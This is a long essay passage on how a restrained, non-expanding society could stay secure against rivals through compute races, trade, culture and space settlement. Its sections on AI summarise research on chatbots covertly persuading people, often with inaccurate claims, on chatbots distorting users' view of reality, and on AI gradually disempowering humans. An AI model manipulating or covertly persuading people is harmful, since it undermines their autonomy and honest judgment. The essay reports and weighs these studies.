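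Researchers and laboratories need little land, but computing takes chips, electricity and a lot of money. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, the company spends more in a year than Malta's economy produces. Small states could pool their money, as European countries have done for particle physics at CERN since 1954.

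Some experiments need territory. Britain tested its first nuclear weapons in Australia, and France tested its own in Algeria and later in Polynesia. Testing a projectile at 90 percent of the speed of light would take far more room, about 79 AU even if it accelerated at 1,000 times Earth's gravity. That is more than twice the distance from the Sun to Neptune. A society has that much room if it holds a star system rather than a single planet.

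### How a smaller actor can stay close

The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, is home to ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines for chips, and Taiwan, with about 23 million, is home to TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker. Neither company could have reached that position alone, since ASML buys lasers and mirrors from Germany and TSMC buys machines from ASML. But a small country that leads in one field has something to trade for what it lacks in others.

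Followers also benefit because copying a discovery usually takes fewer resources than making it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders generally overestimate the figure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because developers need huge amounts for experiments and for producing training data. A follower that learned the results could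 skip many of the experiments.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates how quickly such improvements accumulate. In Epoch AI's summary, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, compared with an older estimate of three times less. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match earlier models falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the post objected that this result depended on a few models whose developers had used compute wastefully. Later models can easily match those with less compute, so the higher figures may be poor evidence of progress at the frontier.

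The table shows how long a follower must wait before it can afford to train a model as good as the leader's current one, if it learns the new methods as they appear.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait with a tenth of the leader's compute | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

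The leader will have moved on by then, so the follower stays behind, but by a limited amount.

Technological maturity would eventually close the gap, because followers can catch up once the leader runs out of useful things to invent. A cost ratio measured between equals would then apply again. How long that takes depends on whether ideas spread. In Jones's equation with λ at 1, an isolated society with a ninth of its rival's research effort needs nine times as long to reach the same point. If the rival gets there in 1,000 years, the society is exposed to better weapons for another 8,000. If the society can copy each discovery within a century, its exposure lasts at most a century after the rival finishes.

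### Secrecy and restricted access

AI companies already hide much of what a follower would need. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even Anthropic's training compute weakens its competitive position, according to IT之家. In 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because that evidence could help other developers.

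Kokotajlo pointed out that secrecy can put a group ahead even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. If everyone else publishes 90 discoveries and one group makes 10 and hides them, that group can use 100 and the others only 90. A critic replied that the group would fall behind because it would lose the income from selling its inventions. But AI companies can sell access to a model without revealing how they made it. A restrained actor that publishes its research to reassure its neighbors therefore gives an advantage to any rival that keeps its own research secret.

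In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and trail the best public models by some months. The leading companies' unreleased models are further ahead. Anthropic's best public model as of early December scores 179.4 on an index the company uses to combine many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports that an internal model had reached 181.8 in September and another 186.3 in November. Someone who could use only public models was therefore at least two months behind Anthropic's staff.

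Part of the dispute over that lag concerns distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The practice is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

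If the official is right, followers are close partly because the leaders sell them access, and leaders could make that access harder to get. Followers also can't distill a model that its developer keeps in-house. If the other two are right, China's own researchers would keep the gap fairly small even without distillation.

Governments can also restrict hardware. Barnett (2025) notes that states may use control over computing power to limit their rivals' AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports keeping American export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. A restrained actor could lose access to chips if a supplier distrusted it or feared that it would resell them.

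An actor with less compute may not be able to make up the difference with better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats algorithmic progress as a product of investment in compute, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Some methods also improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A follower with only enough compute for the small run might reasonably discard the method.

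### When research outruns copying

The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. At the ordinary pace of research, a four-year lag was survivable. If AI made research 100 times faster for the leader alone, the same lag would equal 400 years of progress at the old pace.

In an exchange with Davidson about whether one country could outgrow the rest, Kokotajlo argued that engineers who take a product apart to copy it work at human speed, so an AI-driven leader would make the product obsolete before they finished. Spying would get harder too, because a company staffed by AIs has few humans to recruit.

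Davidson replied that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with a working example. He also thought spies account for only a small part of the spread of technology. Kokotajlo agreed that copying could keep pace if both sides had similar AI, but he was imagining a leader whose rivals were six months behind. If copying a product takes a year at human speed, a follower whose AI works 10 times faster needs about five weeks, but a leader working 100 times faster makes 10 years of human-speed progress in that time.

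Davidson accepted that a follower with older AI might copy too slowly. He expected the gap to narrow once the burst of software progress ended, if building the new factories still took years. Followers might also get the leader's best AI if competing companies sold it.

A follower may not know how far behind it is. Britain read much of Germany's Enigma traffic during the Second World War, while German experts still believed the cipher was secure. An actor can compensate for a lag it knows about by spending more on defense or seeking allies, but it has no reason to do either if its rival keeps a breakthrough secret until the attack.

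### What a short pause costs

A cautious society might also want to slow down its research. Amodei proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, between developing a much more capable AI model and using it to help build later ones. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, a delay of t days leaves it a factor of 6^(t/365) behind where it would have been.

| Time lost | Factor at the current pace | Factor if progress were 10 times faster |
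|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.07 | 2 |
| 60 days | 1.3 | 19 |
| 90 days | 1.6 | 83 |
| 1 year | 6 | 60 million |

At the current pace of progress, a developer could make up for a 60-day delay with about a third more compute. During very fast progress, when caution may matter most, the same delay could lose it the race. Even the estimate for the current pace is only a rough guide to military competition, because efficiency in training AI is not the same as military strength.

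The table also assumes that research stops during the wait. Under Amodei's proposal, research would continue with the previous model, but each new model would have to wait, so the delays would add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. Lifland (2026) expects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates rely on a model from the same group, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

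Anthropic has committed to only 14 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

A k above 1 allows a defender some delay. If the efficiency gap carried over fully to weapons, a defender with k at 10 could fall 15 months behind an equally rich rival before its holding stopped being safe. Lifland thinks that making the risks from AI very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. The reflecting society has the same problem on a larger scale. It could stop settling stars for centuries while continuing its research, but it could not safely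 stop the research unless its rivals did too.

### Research without deployment

A non-expanding actor can also develop weapons and defenses without deploying them. Sweden studied nuclear weapons for two decades before signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Japan has the expertise and plutonium to build them but has chosen not to. A society that does this kind of research learns what others could do to it, and the research usually alarms neighbors less than a finished arsenal would.

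Whether designs are enough depends on how much warning the society gets. With 280,000 years' notice of a projectile from Andromeda, it could wait to build interceptors until it saw the launch. It would have to disperse against lasers in advance. Within a solar system, a fast projectile can arrive less than a minute after anyone sees it, so an interceptor that exists only as a design is useless.

Equipment that nobody has used also tends to fail. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo that, partly to save money, it had barely tested with live warheads. The torpedoes ran too deep, and many exploded early or not at all. The navy took almost two years of war to correct the faults. A society that never deploys anything has to spend heavily on realistic tests, which its neighbors may notice. It also forgoes the income and experience that companies get from customers. In Sytsma's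 model, experience from wider use helps keep the leader ahead.

Undeployed weapons deter only rivals who know about them and believe they would work. Rivals who know about them may attack before production starts, as Signorino and Tarar's finding about long-term potential suggests. Someone who intends to build the weapons can also steal the designs. The research itself can be dangerous. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory had sent them.

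A restrained actor could deploy a few interceptors for training and keep the factories ready to make more. If the number doubled every month, 10 interceptors would become more than 10,000 in ten months. That is fast enough against a rival that needs years to assemble a fleet, though the rival might see the idle factories as preparation for an attack.

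## How a militarily secure society can be lost through trade, culture and persuasion

A well-armed society can still lose its independence if its members give it up. Newfoundland governed itself as a dominion of the British Empire until 1934, when heavy debts led its legislature to hand power to a commission appointed by Britain. In 1948 its people voted by 52 percent to 48 to join Canada. Many Newfoundlanders were better off afterwards, but Newfoundland had stopped being a separate country without anyone invading it.

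Military defenses protect a holding from seizure, but they don't stop its owners from selling it, moving away, imitating outsiders or changing their minds about what they want. When k is high, war takes a lot of resources but trade and persuasion are no harder than before, so an expansionist actor has a reason to try them. Wiblin notes that an attacker with a concrete goal, such as stopping another civilization from doing something it dislikes, might achieve it with far fewer resources through negotiation or trade.

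Millidge sets this danger aside by assuming a unified, self-correcting civilization, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to scatter people across billions of habitats. A correction could take 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, while spoken Latin became French, Spanish and Italian in about a thousand. The reflecting society could stay in closer touch because its 10 star systems are only a few light-years apart, but someone would still have to decide which new ideas were errors.

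### Dependence on a richer partner

Trade can make a small society dependent even when both sides gain from it. Suppose each star system produces 10 units a year, so the reflecting society produces 100 and its rival 900. If they trade 20 units, that is 20 percent of the society's output but about 2 percent of the rival's. The rival can threaten to stop trading at little risk, and the imbalance gets worse if the rival keeps outgrowing the society.

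The danger also depends on whether anyone else can supply the same goods. If one partner provides a fraction s of some input, the other suppliers must multiply their output by 1/(1 − s) to replace it. They must produce twice as much if s is 50 percent, 5 times as much at 80 percent, and 20 times as much at 95 percent. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, likewise finds that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply. The paper estimates that American power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing, and that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key sectors. Diversifying may therefore protect a small country on Earth, but a star system with only one neighbor has nobody else to buy from.

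Governments often use economic pressure. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Sanctions*, report that about 200 sanctions programs were in place a decade earlier and that the number has risen sharply since. Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2015) compared 160 countries between 1976 and 2012 and estimated that sanctions by many countries together cut a target's GDP by about a quarter over ten years. Their estimate for sanctions by the United States alone was 13 percent, but that result could be due to chance.

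Even so, most targets don't give in. According to CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), researchers agree that ordinary trade and financial sanctions produce some meaningful change in behavior about 40 percent of the time, and most narrowly targeted ones about 20 percent. Such a change is also much less than giving up independence. But these figures may understate the power of economic threats, because they leave out governments that give in before sanctions are imposed.

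*International Economic Sanctions* describes a model by Eaton and Engers in which sanctions succeed only if the sender can bear the costs for longer than the target can resist. This favors a large rival over a small target. The Leibniz Association's *Effective sanctions* (2025) lists developing countries and economies with one-sided exports among the most vulnerable to sanctions.

From 1876 the United States admitted Hawaiian sugar free of duty, and Hawaii soon sold nearly all its exports there. In 1890 Congress dropped the duty on other countries' sugar and promised American growers a bounty, which wiped out Hawaii's advantage and gave its planters a reason to want annexation. In 1893, after American troops had come ashore, a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the queen, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Trade alone did not defeat the kingdom,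 since it also had hardly any army. But coastal defenses would not have stopped the men who took power, because they already lived there.

A society can also gradually sell what it owns to foreigners. If its members sell 2 percent of their remaining assets each year, after 50 years they will own only 36 percent of what they started with. Military strength helps the society take back land and mines, which foreign owners cannot carry off. Mexico nationalized its foreign-owned oil industry in 1938 and kept it despite a boycott. But nationalization deters other investors, and foreign owners with enough political influence can prevent it.

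A militarily secure society can still lose its skilled people to emigration. Roughly 3 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and well trained, before the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. If 3 percent of a society's engineers leave each year and nobody replaces them, half are gone after 23 years, including many of those who maintain its defenses.

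### Imitation, births and copied minds

People tend to copy neighbors who seem successful. If 1 percent of a society's remaining traditional members adopt a richer neighbor's way of life each year and none return, half will have changed after 69 years. The old culture may survive but have little influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

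Migration and births can change what most people in a society want without anyone changing their mind. The Amish, a North American religious community that limits its use of modern technology, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today, mainly because they have large families and most of their children stay. A group with different values that starts at 1 percent of a society and grows 3 percent a year faster than everyone else would become the majority after about 155 years. Real cases are usually slower, because birth rates converge and the descendants of migrants often adopt much of the culture around them.

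If minds could run on computers, a group could grow by copying its members. A group that began as 1 percent of the population and doubled every month, while the rest stayed the same size, would be a majority in less than seven months. A society that gave every mind a vote would have to limit copying or change its voting rules before copying began.

Values can also change without outside influence. In a December 2025 talk, Millidge argued that people learn most of their values from their culture, and that when competition eases, values drift, mostly for the worse. If he is right, easy defense could cause this drift, because a society with little to fear from its neighbors faces less competition. But his main measure of "worse" is competitive fitness. A restrained actor has already given up some fitness on purpose, so it might welcome some of the changes he regards as decay.

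### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies to AI without an invasion, a coup or any plot by AI systems. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them. Pay for work makes up about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology depends on living followers to spread it, which limits how much damage it can do to them.

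Each of these ties weakens as AI takes over the work. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation. Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI companies have less reason to listen to voters, as in some oil states that depend little on their citizens. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

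Repairing one institution can weaken another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. If it protects them from manipulative AI by policing what anyone may publish, it gains great power over what they believe.

A restrained actor that refused to automate would fall behind in growth and technology until its military defenses failed. To stay safe from its neighbors, a restrained actor may therefore have to hand more and more work to AI, even though this weakens its people's control at home.

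The paper describes how this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is or how long it would take. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for optimism. Norway has earned enormous oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. However, Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it hasn't faced the full problem.

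### How well AI persuades

An outsider could also try to change what a society wants by arguing with its members. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested AI persuasion on 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. In an average version of the experiment, the AI moved them 9.4 points toward its side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

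Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. The researchers also took a model small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so an attacker doesn't need the best AI to persuade people.

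About 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and 29.7 percent of its claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who had strong incentives to win.

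| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters.

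Most of the persuasive effect faded. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Repeating the conversation would help an attacker, but perhaps only up to a point. Suppose each conversation moves people 10 points, 40 percent of the effect survives each month, and the effects add up. With one conversation a month, the shift would eventually peak at about 17 points after each conversation and fall to about 7 before the next. The attacker would have to keep talking to people to maintain the shift. Nobody has tested whether repeated effects add up this way.

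It is also hard to get people to have persuasive conversations with AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

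Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations toward economics. Those who did encounter it shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so a passing remark is evidently much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company serious about persuasion could train its model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions, and could continue for years.

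A small or temporary effect can still decide an irreversible choice. If one voter in ten had an openly persuasive conversation just before a referendum, the result might shift by up to 2 percentage points, nearly enough to reverse Newfoundland's vote. The experiments provide much weaker evidence about whether AI could change a society's basic values. They measured opinions on particular policies, and the longest follow-up lasted less than a year, far less time than a child who grows up with an AI companion will spend talking to it.

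### Defenses that leave the door open

A society can screen foreign purchases without banning them all. In 2021 Norway stopped a Russian-controlled company from buying Bergen Engines, which supplied the Norwegian navy. Screening works well for a single sensitive company, but it can miss thousands of small sales that matter only in total. A limit on the overall foreign share of land or key industries would restrict those sales too, but sellers would get lower prices.

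Warnings help people resist persuasion by AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the AI's persuasive effect by about half without significantly reducing participants' trust in AI in general.

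Because much of the effect fades within months, a society could also require two votes at least a year apart before any irreversible decision. Newfoundland held two referendums in 1948, but only seven weeks apart. A return to self-government led in the first, which had three options, but union with Canada won the second, which had two. A longer gap would give people time to check what they had heard, though it would not stop a persistent attacker.

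People would probably need help checking a persuader's claims. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false. A trusted AI adviser could check claims as fast as a hostile AI could produce them, but AI models can be persuaded too. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) examined whether models changed their stance on a controversial claim and kept the new one through eight unrelated exchanges. Appeals to authority and to evidence made lasting changes more common in a GPT model and a Mistral model, while a Llama model often changed its stance even without such tactics. If a whole society relies on one adviser, an attacker who persuades that adviser may be able to influence everyone.

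Advisers can also mislead people when no attacker is involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, though actual distortion was rarer. Even at that low rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with that potential.

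The choice of supplier also matters, because a company can decide which positions its models argue for. A restrained actor that rents AI advisers from a rival gives that rival a way to influence its people. The actor could instead use advisers from several companies and regularly compare their answers to the same questions. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outside auditors can look for it there.

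### What closure costs

A society could instead shut out foreign goods, people and ideas. Japan's rulers did much of this from the 1630s to the 1850s, when they expelled Christian missionaries, limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki and forbade Japanese people to travel abroad. The economists Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated in 2005 that the lost gains from trade came to at most 8 or 9 percent of Japan's income. Falling behind in technology hurt Japan more. When American steamships arrived in 1853, Japan had nothing to match them, and it signed a treaty opening two ports the next year.

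On Earth, a country can avoid total dependence without closing itself off completely. In an earlier version of their paper, Clayton and colleagues describe the trade-off between security and the gains from trade, and warn that when many countries cut their dependence separately, they destroy more of those gains than they need to.

For the reflecting society, closure also threatens the purpose of waiting, because outsiders may have evidence, arguments or ways of living that it has never considered. Without them, it might never correct its founders' mistakes, however long it reflects. Closure also gives someone inside the society the power to decide what everyone else may hear, and that person may not want the reflection to reach certain conclusions. An actor that only wants to preserve its present way of life loses less by closing itself off.

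In 1720 Japan's rulers relaxed their ban on foreign books. In 1771 a group of doctors took a Dutch anatomy text to a dissection and found that its drawings matched the body better than the texts they had been taught from. They changed their minds because of evidence they could check themselves, which was a good reason whatever the Dutch wanted. The reflecting society could likewise accept books and data from its rival while keeping out AI systems that argue back.

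A change in a society's values looks like learning if people would still endorse it after hearing the best opposing case, correcting any false claims and finding out who persuaded them and why. It looks like loss if their support depends on not knowing these things. If every change of values counted as a loss, the abolition of slavery would be a loss for every society that once accepted it.

By this standard, the AI conversations are a mixed case. Most of the claims were accurate, so many people probably learned something. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a change of mind is little evidence that the new view is better. Shutting out persuasive AI would also mean losing its benefits. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

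One weakness of the test is that an outsider can also change the standards people use to apply it. If a rival first convinces the reflecting society that quick decisions are a virtue, its members may abolish the second vote themselves and believe they have learned something.

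## What selection does under each balance

According to the selection argument, restrained actors end up with almost no influence even if no society ever changes its mind. How much they lose depends on whether their neighbors can capture what they hold, can only destroy it, or can only outgrow them.

### The race at the frontier

In Hanson's 1998 model, settlers stop at each star system to build the ships for the next trip, so the speed that keeps them in front includes the time they spend at each stop:

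average speed = length of each trip / (travel time + time at each stop).

Suppose a group of settlers travels 10 light-years at a time at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and then spends 30 years building the next ships. The group advances 10 light-years every 50 years. A second group has the same ships but spends five extra years at each stop making sure that its machines don't suffer. After 10,000 years the first group is 2,000 light-years from home and the second is about 180 light-years behind. Wherever both groups head the same way, the second finds the good systems already settled.

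In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argued that this process requires settlers' characters to stay stable from one generation to the next and differ enough between groups, and settlers to compete for many generations. He estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

Selection may act over only a few generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts Hanson's short trips with a model of long-range settlement that has only a few generations. If careful settlers lose 1 percent of their numbers relative to hasty ones in each generation, their relative numbers fall to 13 percent of the starting level after the example's 200 generations, but only to 98 percent after two.

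Hanson's 2008 version also assumes that invading even a moderately developed system takes more resources than it yields. The first settlers can therefore keep their system, and once the frontier has moved on, a region belongs to the people the leading settlers left behind. The race selects only weakly against leaving a few people behind, so Hanson thinks the way of life of those who stay could be fairly arbitrary. Easy defense would protect them from much of the competition that shaped their ancestors, though nearly all of them would descend from people who raced.

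### Racing first and using the resources later

Shulman's 2012 argument for expanding first and making happy lives later depends on good values adding very little to a ship's load. A ship that can build industry at a new star already has to carry an enormous amount of information. Instructions to start making happy lives eventually might add a billionth to that information and slow the ship by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, about the same as leaving four days late.

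Shulman added that the race must end, because only a limited number of galaxies are within reach. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact until then. The society would also have no reason to burn up the last galaxies for speed, since it would have nowhere left to go.

One reader objected that the plan works only if settlers can defend their systems efficiently. Otherwise they would have to keep putting all their resources into attack and defense, and the happy lives might never begin. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large and that settlers in danger could at least use their resources quickly, even if they had hoped to save them.

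Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends this reasoning beyond the settlement of space. If ten equal actors all use the best strategy available, each can expect about a tenth of the total. A restrained actor can't count on that share because it refuses to use the strategy.

Christiano didn't think the assumption was exactly true. People who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, which he counted as a one-time loss. They might also hand their resources to an AI whose aims don't match their own.

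Carlsmith lists ways the assumption could fail besides locust-like rivals. An actor that won't lie or steal may lose to one that will. The fastest way to grow may involve exploitation or suffering, which only some actors mind causing. Protecting fragile biological humans creates a weak point, and preventing values from drifting takes resources that a rival less concerned about drift can save. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, and actors that reflect less may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. Carlsmith admits that he can choose a rival to suit each weakness. A real competitor may have scruples and vulnerabilities of its own.

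Jim Buhler argues that concern for suffering is an especially large disadvantage in such a race. Suppose two groups both want to spread happiness through space, but only one of them minds causing suffering. That group has to consider what its expansion might lead to, so it tends to arrive later. It can't postpone all these questions until after the race, because some of the suffering would happen on the way. Before leaving, it would have to work out whether the programs running its ships can suffer and how to avoid terrible conflicts with anyone it meets.

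Buhler is very unsure how strong this effect is. In the frontier example, the group lost the race because it took five extra years at every stop. If it could settle these questions once, before its first launch, it would be delayed by only five years in total.

### Ten actors and a thousand star systems

A simple model shows how the restrained actor's losses depend on the balance. Ten actors hold one star system each, and another 990 are unclaimed. Nine actors expand at the same pace while the tenth stays home. If defense is strong enough for the tenth to keep its system, the nine end up with 111 systems each, and the tenth's share of all settled systems falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. If not, its share falls to zero.

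| Balance | The restrained actor | The nine expansionist actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong defense** | Keeps its one system | Keep 111 systems each |
| **Nearly even** | Spends most or all of its output on weapons, and may still lose its system | Spend much of what they gained on weapons |
| **Cheap conquest** | Ends with nothing | Fight until one or a few own everything |
| **Cheap destruction without conquest** | Keeps its one system until someone destroys it | Lose systems but can replace them |

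The first row applies only if defense is very strong. If every actor can put all its resources into a war, the tenth actor is safe from a single neighbor when k is above 111, and from all nine together when k is above 999. If it had expanded too, all ten would hold 100 systems each, and a k above 9 would protect it from the other nine combined.

When conquest takes few resources, each captured system also helps its new owner capture the next. Most expansionist actors therefore lose everything, as restrained actors do, and selection favors those that attack early and effectively. The restrained actors' values disappear completely unless the conqueror happens to share them.

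When the balance is nearly even, the contest can consume most of the prize. In a standard economic model of contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each of nine equal contenders then does best by spending 8/81 of the prize, so together they spend eight-ninths of it. If the prize is the 999 systems they hold, each contender has grown from one system to 111 but has only about 12 systems' worth of resources left for anything besides weapons.

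The tenth actor is in a worse position. At k = 2, it must spend 56 percent of its output to be safe from one neighbor that devotes 1 percent to attacking forces. If the neighbor devotes 2 percent, even the tenth actor's whole output isn't enough.

All nine would gain by agreeing to disarm. Carlsmith is optimistic about stopping this kind of waste because everyone involved dislikes it. The exception is a locust-like actor, which would enjoy building the weapons.

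Hanson allowed that destroying a distant system might take few resources even if conquering it took many. Suppose each system has an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed every thousand years. A restrained actor with one system has a 37 percent chance of still having it after 100,000 years. An actor with 111 systems loses about one every thousand years and can settle a replacement. Selection therefore favors expansion even though no one captures another actor's systems.

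The restrained actor can narrow that gap by hiding, or by scattering its habitats so that a single attack can't destroy them all.

### A first division that lasts

Strong defense protects the restrained actor's one system but makes the other 999 permanently unavailable to it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that if star systems are very easy to defend, the first division of them could last indefinitely, much as Millidge and Wiblin expect for whole galaxies. Owners might still sell systems or give them away, but the later distribution would depend heavily on who started with what.

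How the systems are divided would then matter enormously. If they went to whoever arrived first, the groups most powerful during settlement could keep that power forever. An auction would favor whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill warns that even a principled scheme could go badly if its principles were mistaken.

An actor that sits out the settlement phase loses more when holdings are permanent. Under strong defense, the restrained actor's share stays at 0.1 percent. If upheavals instead reassigned a tenth of all systems in each era, at random among the ten actors, that share would rise to about 6.5 percent after ten eras and eventually approach 10 percent.

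Real wars usually favor the side with more resources, though, so weaker defenses would probably not help an actor with a single system regain much. Strong defense adds most to what an actor loses by waiting if luck or new inventions would otherwise have overturned the initial division of resources. MacAskill notes that past periods of easy defense, such as the age of castles, ended when attackers found new methods. The division therefore lasts only if defense keeps its advantage until technological maturity and afterwards.

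The settlement phase could also start early. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every reachable galaxy beyond it, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. A society that planned to reflect for centuries could find that others had already divided up space before it finished.

### Agreed shares

The ten actors could agree in advance to take 100 systems each. Nobody would then need to use up resources to arrive first, and a cautious actor could settle its share slowly.

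Enforcing the agreement would be difficult. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a message to an online discussion, Hanson (1998) called cheats "sooners", after the settlers who slipped into Oklahoma before the 1889 land rush officially began. An agreement that works slows everyone down, so a cheat traveling at full speed gets ahead. The resources needed to catch it grow roughly exponentially with its lead. If they doubled with every 10 light-years, catching a cheat 100 light-years ahead would take about a thousand times as many resources as catching one that had just left.

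The actors therefore have to settle the matter early. Hanson argued that while the home economy is still growing and innovating quickly, later ships will be better equipped and can overrun anyone who cheats. Once that growth slows and enough different groups are far away, threats and rewards from home stop working.

Settlers could also carry enforcement with them. Forethought suggests that two countries could bind themselves indefinitely by making all their military and police AI loyal to a treaty, provided each could verify the other's systems. For settlement, this would mean inspecting every ship before launch. A single ship that escaped inspection could copy itself at each stop, so inspectors could miss very few.

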